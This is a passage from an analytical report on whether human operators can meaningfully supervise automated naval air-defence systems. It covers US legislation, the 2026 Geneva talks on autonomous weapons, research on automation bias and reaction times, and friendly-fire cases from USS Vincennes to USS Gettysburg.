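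The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its June 2026 draft of the authorisation act for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and specify what that requires. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its action, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The system must give its controllers adequate data and keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. In the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it evidently sees no conflict between the two aims.

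These requirements would improve on the phrase alone. The inattentive approver would at least leave a record that investigators could check, and a register of near misses might reveal the habit before it killed anyone. But the requirement for a means of intervention, as reported, sets no minimum time, so a two-second veto could technically satisfy it.

The draft is not law. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that an attempt to open debate in the Senate failed on 14 July, that the House passed its own bill 216 to 212 on 22 July, and that committee staff were negotiating a compromise in mid-November. Talks continued into early December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. If the two chambers don't finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. The framework would probably return anyway, because it largely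 follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and Reed is in line to chair the committee in the new Congress.

### The Geneva review conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its 128 parties act by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. The convention's review conference, held every five years, met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of 21 November.

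A group of government experts gave the conference a report with "elements for an instrument". Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots campaign, asked states to use the report as the basis for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The protocol would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The conference instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument whose legal status remains open. The experts are to recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to the Turkish broadcaster Anews.

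Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said that the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The Secretary-General had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules, and noted that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stresses the same failure. Both descriptions are accurate, because after more than ten years of discussion the parties have agreed to produce a text but have not agreed to make it binding.

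In earlier rounds, the United States favoured non-binding principles and national reviews of new weapons, while Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law was sufficient. China said in 2018 that it supported a ban, but only on weapons that were all at once lethal, free of human intervention throughout, impossible to switch off, indiscriminate and able to evolve by themselves. No naval system now at sea would meet that definition. Austria and many smaller states pressed for a treaty. Under the consensus rule, the experts will have to find wording that all these states accept or leave the legal question unresolved.

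A treaty based on the ICRC's proposals would probably leave most ship defences in place. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly, and to restrict the rest. A gun that uses fixed criteria to fire at objects closing at missile speed falls into the restricted group. Its crew might have to show that they had limited the sector it covered and the hours it ran, and had kept someone at the panel, as careful captains already do. The long-range automatic modes would need more thought, because they can reach aircraft many minutes away, and a ban on targeting people directly does not cover an airliner that the combat system has labelled hostile.

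## Whether people can judge and intervene in seconds

An operator at the panel protects an airliner only if they can recognise a mistaken engagement and stop it in time. People who say that humans are too slow for missile defence often don't specify whether they mean too slow to press a key or to judge whether they should.

### Noticing, understanding, judging and acting

To intervene, the supervisor has to notice that something needs attention, understand what the contact is doing and what the combat system is about to do, judge whether the shot would be right, and act.

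In the earlier example of the friendly jet with a broken transponder, the supervised automatic setting gives a ten-second warning before launch. Suppose the supervisor takes 2 seconds to notice the warning, 4 to find the track and read its height, speed and history, 2 to judge and 1 to press the key, which leaves one second to spare. The label is still "unknown", and nothing in the radar data marks the jet as friendly. To get a good reason to stop the shot, the supervisor has to ask the carrier whether an aircraft is overdue, which might take 15 seconds. These times are guesses, but they show how a supervisor can have enough time to stop a launch without having enough to find out whether the jet is likely to be friendly. Unless they already know that an aircraft is overdue, they must either veto on suspicion or let the system fire.

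A vague doubt is reason enough to stop a shot at the jet, because the officers can still fire later. If the target is a missile at 900 m/s, the ship may not get another chance to fire, so the supervisor needs a much better reason to stop the shot and has much less time to find one.

### Experienced crews in the TADMUS tests

After the Vincennes shootdown, the US Navy set up the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme. Its researchers tested experienced officers in simulated combat information centers, so their results are more relevant to warships than most later work, although they date from the 1990s.

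Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, start from an analysis of how captains and tactical action officers think. In 87 per cent of the exchanges they used to assess a situation, the officers matched events to ones they had met before, and in 12 per cent they built a story to explain what they saw. They chose their response almost entirely by recognising a tactic that fitted the rules of engagement.

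Recognition is quick, which helps explain how an experienced officer can decide in seconds. But when a harmless contact resembles a familiar threat, the officer can mistake it for that threat just as quickly.

Officers in the first tests, who used the Navy's existing displays, periodically lost situational awareness. They confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, remembered a climbing contact as descending, and attached a past event to the wrong track. Some kept their first assessment of a threat throughout the scenario despite new information. More time would not necessarily correct such errors, because an officer who remembers a climbing contact as descending may use the time to find more reasons to fire.

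The researchers then built displays to reduce how much the officers had to remember, without making decisions for them. One plotted a track's height and distance over time, along with the range of its weapons and of the ship's weapons. Another listed the evidence for and against the current assessment and the assumptions an officer had to make to accept it.

Eight expert teams, each led by a captain and a tactical action officer, ran four simulated peacekeeping scenarios crowded with ambiguous contacts. Each team had the new displays for two scenarios and only the existing ones for the other two. At set moments, the experimenters asked the teams which contacts mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. With the new displays, the teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, but not late, perhaps because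 the threats were obvious by then. They also took timely defensive action against imminent threats more often and spent less of their conversation exchanging basic sensor data.

These results are encouraging and come from the right kind of participant, but they mostly concern recognising and countering real threats. The officers' informed opinion was that the display of evidence would help prevent mistaken shots at friendly or neutral aircraft, but Morrison and colleagues do not report a rate of such shots. The displays made no difference to how often teams warned contacts or illuminated them with radar. Several experts argued that a commander who understands the situation well might rightly hold back from such provocative steps. They may be right, but if both more warnings and fewer can count as success, we can't use this measure to judge whether the displays improved restraint.

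### Attention over a long watch

Unlike the busy TADMUS teams, a supervisor of an automatic mode may have nothing to do for hours, which creates a different problem at the first stage, noticing.

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why British radar operators missed the echoes of submarines. He asked servicemen to watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in one-second steps and report its occasional double steps. They missed about 16 per cent of these in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

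Modern combat systems sound alarms, so a crew seldom depends on one person spotting a faint echo, but no alarm sounds when the system mislabels a friendly aircraft. Such errors are also rare, which makes people worse at finding them. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that volunteers searching cluttered pictures for a tool missed it 7 per cent of the time when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did.

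Dependable automation makes people worse at catching its failures. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers flew a simple flight simulation while automation monitored the engine gauges. They caught about 82 per cent of the automation's failures when its reliability varied during the session, but only about 33 per cent when it stayed constant.

Suppose a combat system wrongly proposes to fire 50 times in every 1,000 engagements and its supervisor catches 80 per cent of the errors, so 10 wrong shots get through. If engineers cut the errors to 10 in 1,000 but the supervisor, now used to a dependable machine, catches only a third of them, about 7 get through. The ship is somewhat safer, but the supervisor now prevents about 3 wrong shots instead of 40, and the Navy can no longer rely much on the supervisor to catch the errors that remain.

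Automation can also weaken the second stage, understanding. Specialists use the term "situation awareness" for a person's grasp of what is around them, what it means and what will happen next. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had volunteers choose driving routes with help from software, at several levels of automation, and then made the software fail. Those who had used full automation then took longer to decide by themselves. They had taken in the basic facts about as well as the others but understood less of what they meant. A naval supervisor in that state could read out a track's height and speed correctly without realising that they fit a fighter returning to its carrier.

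In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments on automation. More automation improved routine performance but made people worse at coping when it failed, especially if it had been choosing actions as well as analysing information. This supports Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's advice to be more cautious about automating risky choices than data gathering.

### How long drivers need to take back control

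Researchers have timed interventions far more often in cars than on warships. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a simulator, perhaps reading or playing a game while automation drives, until an alarm sounds and the volunteer has to take over. Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies in 2019 and found a mean takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. The averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds.

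These experiments usually stop timing when the driver brakes, steers or takes hold of the wheel, so the figure mainly describes how fast people act. Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter measured understanding more directly in 2017. They showed 34 people animated clips of traffic lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to mark the surrounding cars on an overhead diagram and estimate their relative speeds. Errors in position stopped shrinking once the clips lasted about 7 to 12 seconds, but errors in speed were still shrinking at 20 seconds. A driver can therefore take hold of the wheel several seconds before knowing where the other cars are and how fast they are moving.

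Some people also respond much more slowly than the average. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over from automation when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when the driver had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds when the driver had been reading, and the slowest response took nearly 26 seconds. A five-second limit would have been too short for more than half of the handovers in which the driver had been reading. People do react faster when they have to, but less well. Christian Gold and colleagues found in 2013 that drivers with five seconds' warning reacted sooner than drivers with seven, but checked their mirrors less and braked more.

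These times can't be applied directly to naval combat. A driver who hasn't yet worked out what is happening can usually brake safely, but a ship under attack may have no safe response. A combat system displays a contact's speed, which a driver has to estimate by eye. The naval supervisor's colleagues have all trained for the job, and some may already have been following the track for several minutes, whereas most of the drivers were new to the automation. But a driver can recognise a stationary lorry by sight, while the supervisor can't tell a pilot's intentions from a radar track. The supervisor might be faster or slower than the driver, but is likely to face a similar delay between being able to act and knowing what to do.

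### Following wrong advice

A supervisor who has time to check a machine's output may still accept it without checking adequately. This tendency, called automation bias, leads people to miss problems when the machine gives no alert and to follow its advice when it is wrong.

In a 1999 study, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of certain events, compared with 59 per cent for students whose aid failed to announce them. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges in front of them contradicted it and the experimenters had told them the gauges were always right.

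Professional experience does not reliably protect people from automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems their automation had not reported.

Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, studied a slower naval task, redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight to new targets ashore. The operator is attacking a chosen target, so the time pressure differs from that of missile defence. *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by Cummings and Guerlain, describes a test of 64 students who had trained for about an hour and a half and passed a quiz. Using paper mock-ups, the students chose a missile from a table of data, with or without the computer's suggestions highlighted. The test showed a potential for automation bias and found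 that more automation did not necessarily improve performance.

The designers kept automation to a minimum in the final choice of missile because the best one might depend on an intelligence report that another target was about to appear, which the software could not take into account. They did let a computer first rule out missiles with too little fuel or the wrong warhead, since those criteria are fixed and a strike might involve as many as 128 missiles. An officer choosing among missiles, like one who hears that an aircraft is overdue, may have information that the software lacks.

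The largest experiment on identification, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), tested 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw a partly hidden aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answers.

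Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The chance of changing an answer after AI advice was about 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those who knew a little more and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence that comes with a little knowledge and fades with more. But changing an answer is not always a mistake. The participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, hardly better than guessing, and people who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. We also can't tell how much the time limit mattered, because the harder rounds varied both the time and how much of the aircraft was hidden.

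In May 2025 researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, according to the paper's statistical model.

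The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure is doubtful. It is supposed to cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer. With five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, the cadets should have had about 524 easy rounds with AI advice, and the public about 1,560. The paper's totals are 516 and 1,592, which suggests that they include all such rounds. If so, a cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would count as having rejected correct advice. The cadets would still have resisted wrong advice better than the public, because their first answers were right more often and so they had more correct answers that wrong advice could change.

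Military education may explain that advantage, as Kahn and colleagues suggest. The model controls for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but not for the three years between the two surveys or for the kind of person who enters West Point. The cadets were also not naval officers, and they were not in combat.

Both experiments probably understate the problem aboard ship in one respect. Participants committed to an answer before they received any advice, but in a combat information center the software's label is often on the screen before an operator has formed an opinion.

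Professionals can also go wrong by giving a machine's predictions too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI predictions did not improve the performance of professional radiologists on average. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and treated them as independent of what they saw themselves.

That second mistake could easily occur on a warship. Suppose one unidentified contact in ten is hostile, and a hostile contact is five times as likely as a harmless one to descend fast. An officer who sees a fast descent should raise the estimated chance that the contact is hostile from 10 to about 36 per cent. If the software has labelled the contact hostile because of the same descent, the label adds no new evidence. An officer who treats it as a second, equally strong clue will overestimate the chance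 at about 74 per cent.

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested qualified naval watch teams using an AI aid against simulated missiles. Johnson and colleagues based their advice to automate more when time is short on literature reviews and scenario analysis, not on timing operators. The TADMUS tests remain the closest evidence on trained crews in a realistic room, and they used displays designed to leave the decision to the officers.

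### Explanations, confidence displays, delays and training

Explanations may not remedy automation bias, because they can make wrong advice more persuasive. Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that online workers who saw an AI's explanations accepted its advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. The TADMUS display may avoid this by listing the evidence against an assessment beside the evidence for it, but reading it takes time. The officers found it most helpful when a contact was ambiguous and they had time, and they rated the displays that were mostly text as harder to use. An officer with ten seconds left might not look at the listed evidence.

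A confidence display is quicker to read. The aircraft-identification experiments labelled each adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds with the tested advisers and 4.6 per cent with those still in testing, while comparable members of the public changed theirs at nearly the same rate for both (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). The cadets used the label sensibly, but it could not help them find the errors because the experimenters had assigned right and wrong advice regardless of the label.

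A ship's crew would need to know how far to trust the system about a particular contact at a given moment. In 2006, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter studied a similar problem with 30 instructor pilots, who flew a simulator with an aid that advised them about ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw a continually updated estimate of the aid's confidence stalled less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. This is good evidence from trained people, and the estimate probably takes only a glance to read. But producing such an estimate requires software that can detect when its own inputs are failing, and the Gettysburg's operators had no such warning about their identification equipment.

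Designers can also make people think before they see the advice, or make them wait for it. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several such designs in 2021 on 199 online participants, who chose ingredients to make meals healthier. One design made participants decide first, and another showed the advice after 30 seconds. Together, the designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with plain explanations, but did not eliminate it. Participants tended to dislike the designs that helped most.

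A 30-second wait is longer than the decision window for the example missile at 900 m/s and would take up two-fifths of the window for the slower missile. The five-second pause that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes would fit more often. An officer could use it to look at the track again but probably not to get an answer from the carrier, so it would help only if another look could reveal the error. Asking operators to label a contact before the software displays its own label is more promising for aircraft, because they could do it during the quarter of an hour the returning jet takes to approach.

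Training happens before an engagement, so it takes no time away from the decision. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey showed that engineering students who experienced an automated aid's failures during training later checked more of the evidence before accepting its diagnosis, though still not all of it. A navy can train crews the same way in a simulator by mislabeling some friendly aircraft. This is harder at sea, where a false track could distract the crew from a real one.

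*Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, describes a planned final test of the training and displays together. Eight six-person teams of experienced officers would use ordinary simulated consoles, and eight would also have the new displays and about five and a half hours of training. This comparison could show whether the combination works but not how much the training contributes, although five earlier teams had used the displays without the training.

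Their training included a problem that inexperienced officers are often unprepared for. The rules of engagement required a crew to check that an approaching aircraft had left its own country's airspace before warning it, but in the Persian Gulf the aircraft could often release a weapon before leaving that airspace. Teams could replay the scenario, pause it at that point and plan what they would do next time. A crew that has rehearsed the case can recognise it in seconds at sea. Since officers rely so heavily on recognition, the rehearsals also need to include harmless aircraft that behave oddly, or the crew will mainly get faster at recognising attacks.

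## What happened in real engagements

The crews of two American warships in the Persian Gulf made opposite mistakes within fourteen months. On 17 May 1987, the crew of the frigate USS Stark held fire while an Iraqi jet attacked them, and 37 sailors died. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes fired at an Iranian airliner on a scheduled flight and killed all 290 people aboard. Neither ship's weapons were set to fire automatically, and both crews had minutes to identify the aircraft.

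### USS Stark

By 1987 American crews in the Gulf were used to Iraqi jets. Iraq was at war with Iran and had been attacking Iranian oil shipping since March 1984. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, counts 248 ships attacked by the two countries up to June 1987, 153 of them by Iraq. Iraq had no quarrel with the United States, so an Iraqi jet flying down the Gulf was usually a threat only to other countries' ships.

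That evening an American surveillance aircraft reported one such jet to the Stark, and the ship's own radar picked it up at around 9 p.m. At about 9:05 the jet turned towards the ship, but the operators missed the turn. Over the next three minutes the pilot fired two Exocet missiles, from about 22 and then 15 nautical miles. The crew began radioing him at about the same time but got no answer. Nobody saw the missiles on radar. A lookout spotted the first missile seconds before it hit at 9:09, and the second hit about half a minute later.

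Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who investigated for the Navy, found problems that began before the missiles appeared. The captain had left the combat information center, one of the weapon consoles had no operator until the last minutes, the Phalanx gun was in standby, and the crew launched no decoys. The rules of engagement did not prevent the ship from firing, because they allowed it to fire at an aircraft that showed hostile intent. The Navy reprimanded the captain and the tactical action officer.

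An Exocet flies at about 300 m/s, the speed of the slow missile in the earlier timing example, which left officers about 73 seconds to decide after it crossed the radar horizon. The Stark's crew also had the minutes after the jet turned. More time would have helped only if somebody had used it to ask why an Iraqi pilot was now flying at an American ship. A Phalanx in automatic mode wouldn't have needed anyone to ask that question. It might still have failed, because the gun was at the stern and the ship's superstructure blocked its view forward, where the missiles came from. But the Stark is good evidence for leaving a close-in defence running when attack is possible, since the crew never switched on their ship's last protection.

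### USS Vincennes

After the Stark, the Navy told captains in the Gulf more plainly that they did not have to wait to be hit before firing. Will Rogers, the captain of the Vincennes, had that guidance and was in a gun battle with Iranian motorboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used.

The airliner took off at about 10:47 by the ship's clock, and Aegis began tracking it almost at once. An operator reported an identification code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, but the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. A sailor checked the list of airline flights but missed this one. The ship sent ten radio warnings, seven of them on a military frequency that airliners don't monitor. Rogers at first intended to fire at 20 nautical miles but held off, and turned the firing key when the aircraft was about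 11 miles away. According to Dotterway, two missiles hit it at about 10:54, at 13,500 feet and 8 nautical miles from the ship.

Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said about three minutes and 40 seconds passed between Rogers learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. A human was in the loop throughout, by the definitions used earlier.

The system's data showed a climbing aircraft, but several people in the combat information center believed it was descending towards them. This error has two main explanations. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, blamed stress. He thought the crew expected an attack and unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Rogers blamed a change of track number. When two ships' records of the airliner merged, the system gave it a new number and later reused the old one for a distant aircraft that was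 descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have received accurate figures for that aircraft instead of the airliner.

Dotterway compared the system's records with what witnesses remembered about height, range and speed, and her statistical analysis supports Rogers. She concludes that the crew failed to tell two aircraft apart and that stress mattered less than the investigation had supposed. Her findings call for some caution because she also relied on interviews with Rogers, who had an obvious interest in the result. The mix-up and stress could also both have contributed. A reused number could have introduced the false height, and a crew less certain of an attack might have noticed when an aircraft that had been climbing for minutes suddenly appeared thousands of feet lower.

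The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the trouble was stress, crews need better training and perhaps fewer simultaneous tasks. If it was the reused track number, engineers can fix much of it by not reusing track numbers and by showing the captain an aircraft's altitude and whether it is rising or falling. The TADMUS displays are an example of the second approach.

More time might not have saved the airliner. Rogers held fire while the aircraft closed from 20 miles to 11, which gave him about 85 more seconds. In that time the reports reaching him got more alarming, because the false reports that the aircraft was descending came towards the end. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had looked at the same aircraft and decided it was no threat. He had no more time than Rogers, but he wasn't fighting motorboats and nobody had persuaded him that it was an F-14.

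### USS Gettysburg before the shots

The best-documented recent case involves American jets landing on their own carrier. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was responsible for air defence in the strike group of the carrier USS Harry S. Truman, which was fighting the Houthis in the Red Sea. The Truman arrived mid-month and the Gettysburg followed on the 18th. Their crews had worked together too little for this arrangement. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), and a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a ten-day joint exercise to two.

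Nobody from the Gettysburg took part in planning the group's first strike on Yemen. The Navy's report, as quoted by The Aviationist, found that members of the watch team did not understand the timing of the strike, how the jets would leave and return, or how the Houthis might respond. The order of events below comes from accounts of that report in Marine Corps Times, The War Zone and The Aviationist. The times are apparently all in UTC, three hours behind local time.

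| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | The Truman launches its strike |
| About 6 to just after 9 p.m. | The Link 16 data link, which carries aircraft positions between ships and jets, is down |
| During the evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected, and commanders reassign strike jets to shoot down drones and missiles |
| As the jets return | The Gettysburg changes its watch team and limits its radar coverage while a helicopter lands; the radar on the group's surveillance aircraft is also faulty |
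| 11:25 p.m. | The Gettysburg fires an SM-2 interceptor at a returning F/A-18F, whose crew eject before it hits |
| 11:26 p.m. | The Gettysburg fires at another F/A-18F and misses |
| Almost 11:30 p.m. | The strike group's battle watch captain has still not ordered anyone to stop |

That night the group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, a US official said in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. The change to the jets' mission surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern. People on the Gettysburg later believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed, so they had little reason to think an unidentified contact approaching the ships was anything but hostile.

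A returning jet would normally have identified itself by answering the coded radio challenge and reporting its position over Link 16. Both methods had been unreliable for weeks. The War Zone lists several intermittent faults in the identification equipment, including old replies that stayed on the screen and replies that the system failed to attach to the right track. The Washington Times adds that the new watch team did not know about the malfunction, so the handover may have left them without the information they needed to interpret the screen.

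An example with invented numbers shows how much that information mattered. Suppose nine in ten unidentified contacts near the carrier at that hour are returning jets, and working equipment fails to get a reply from a friendly jet 2 per cent of the time. If the equipment works and a contact doesn't reply, the chance that it is friendly falls from 90 to about 15 per cent. If the equipment is broken, the chance stays at 90 per cent. An officer who wrongly believes that the equipment works can therefore reason sensibly from the screen to the wrong conclusion.

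Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This differs from the automation bias in most experiments, because the equipment only labelled the jets "unknown" and the crew completed the identification themselves. The Aviationist says that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown, which is hard to reconcile with the faults it describes in the identification equipment and the surveillance aircraft's radar.

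### Who could have stopped the Gettysburg

Published accounts don't specify the cruiser's Aegis firing mode, but they all attribute the engagement to the captain's decision, and there is no sign that the system fired without him.

Investigators also thought that other people could have prevented the shots. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes their conclusion that people on watch across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required" but failed to give formal forceful backup, the Navy's term for speaking up, insistently if necessary, when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), also lists a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser, along with too little joint training and a lack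 of cohesion in the group.

That finding makes it harder to use the Gettysburg as proof that combat has become too fast for people. The jets had taken off from the neighbouring carrier and were coming back to it, so the group had hours of information about where they had been. The crew had only seconds to act because they mistook jets in the landing pattern for anti-ship missiles, which have to be stopped within a minute or so. Had they identified the jets correctly, they would have faced no deadline.

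More time before the first shot could have helped, but only if somebody had used it to call the carrier and ask which aircraft were in the air. The cruiser's own screens would still have shown the same "unknown" labels.

After the first shot, the problem was getting warnings to someone who would act on them. According to Marine Corps Times, the strike group's lawyer noticed at 11:25 that a supposed cruise missile had friendly "blue tracks" on it. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The War Zone reports confusion about what the cruiser was firing at, and says people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The battle watch captain was silent for five minutes, though his role allowed him to override the ship.

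Investigators concluded that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the shot at the second jet, according to Task & Purpose. Command by negation relies on superiors to step in this way. But the admiral would have had only about a minute between the shots to hear the radio call, believe it, work out which ship was firing and get an order through to it. Lack of time is therefore a plausible part of why he didn't stop the second shot, even though the group had enough time to prevent the first.

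The Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but didn't fire, according to Business Insider. Published accounts don't explain why. Someone may have objected, the captain may have begun to doubt, or the radio call may have got through.

### The date, the time and the second missile

Some accounts date the shootdown to 21 December and others to the 22nd. Marine Corps Times places it shortly before midnight on the 21st in Zulu time (UTC), so the shots at 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. came at 2:25 and 2:26 a.m. on the 22nd in Yemen. This matches the US military's first statement, quoted in Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which gave the time as "the early morning hours of 22 December". Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* gives the UTC date, the 21st. The War Zone's "shortly before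 2 a.m. local time" doesn't quite fit Yemeni time, but the ships may have set their clocks two hours ahead of UTC, which would make it 1:25.

It is less clear how the second missile missed. A few days after the incident, Fox News reported that the Navy was looking into whether the cruiser had switched off the missile's guidance. A year later, AP wrote that the ship "stopped the second missile shortly before impact", and The Washington Times wrote that the missile deactivated. Reporters at both outlets had read the investigation, so it may contain a passage that supports their accounts.

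The aircrew's testimony that the missile passed behind them after its motor burned out neither confirms this nor rules it out. Burn-out is normal, since an SM-2 coasts for the later part of its flight. The missile homes on the ship's radar beam reflected off the target, so it would have missed in much this way if an operator had switched the beam off. But the pilot had lit his afterburners and begun evasive manoeuvres, which could have produced the same result.

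A self-destruct command in the air fits less well, because both men saw the missile explode in the water. Some naval interceptors do have such commands. CSIS's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test* reports that in a 2017 test, a sailor triggered an interceptor's self-destruct sequence by mistakenly labelling the target friendly. But that interceptor was an SM-3, and the Gettysburg fired a different weapon.

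The missile missed behind the jet by about 100 feet. Both Fox News and The Aviationist give that distance, and it fits the crew's estimate of "one to two plane lengths", which is about 60 to 120 feet for an F/A-18F. Business Insider's "a few feet" is probably too close. The public evidence does not establish that anybody on the Gettysburg made the missile miss.

### The verdict on the captain

Investigators found that the decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and was wrong given all the information available to the captain. They also wrote that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him. Hodges left the ship in January 2025 after what The Washington Times describes as a standard two-year tour, so his departure alone doesn't show that the Navy punished him. Officials have declined to say what action they took or against whom.

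Fogarty had judged Rogers more leniently in 1988, finding that he acted prudently on what his crew told him. The judgments differ partly because investigators used different standards. A captain judged by what he believed is excused if his crew gave him false reports, whereas one judged by the information available to him is responsible for failing to find it. The stricter standard suits ships with automated displays, because a captain who only has to trust the screen has little reason to check whether the equipment behind it is working.

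That is a lot to ask of someone who has just learned, in the middle of an attack, that the plan for the returning jets has changed. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the investigation, accepted some of the blame. He wrote that he had failed to assess the accumulated risk in the strike group, and that a better assessment would have inspired a questioning attitude. He could have made that assessment weeks earlier, when the group was not under attack.

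The Navy has since started 15 training initiatives, an officer told The War Zone, and has spent money on the identification software. The software is easier to verify than the training, because nobody will know whether the training has made crews more willing to contradict a captain until another captain is wrong.

### Phalanx guns and friendly ships

In all three cases, a person decided whether the ship would fire. Errors with Phalanx look different because the person often makes the decisive choice before the target appears.

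On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles towards the battleship USS Missouri off Kuwait. One fell into the sea. As the other approached, the Missouri launched chaff, clouds of metallic strips that make a false target for a missile's radar. The Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett, two or three miles away, was in automatic target-acquisition mode. It fixed on the chaff and fired. Four rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody was seriously hurt.

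The Jarrett's crew could have prevented this by blocking the gun from firing toward the Missouri, or by agreeing beforehand with the Missouri's crew on what would happen when either ship launched chaff. Once the burst had begun, an operator would have had only a second or two to see where the rounds were going and stop the gun, with no realistic way to get more time.

The British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down the surviving Silkworm with Sea Dart interceptors. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies expert decisions, interviewed the officer responsible, Michael Riley, and tells the story in *Sources of Power* (1998). American A-6 attack jets had been flying back to their carriers over the same stretch of coast, often with their identification equipment off, and a Silkworm looked much like one of them on radar. Riley felt almost at once that this contact was a missile. He waited about 40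 seconds for another radar to measure its height, learned that it was at about 1,000 feet, lower than the jets usually flew, and fired.

Hours passed before anyone could confirm that Riley had not killed an American crew. Klein thinks Riley was responding to a cue he couldn't name. A low-flying object becomes visible against the clutter of the coast later than a higher one, so the contact first appeared farther out to sea than an A-6 would have. Riley's expert recognition was impressive, and he used the wait well, since the height reading was new evidence from a different source. The example is also frightening, because if the contact had been an A-6 on an unusual flight path, the same intuition would have led Riley to shoot down a friendly aircraft, a mistake like Rogers's.

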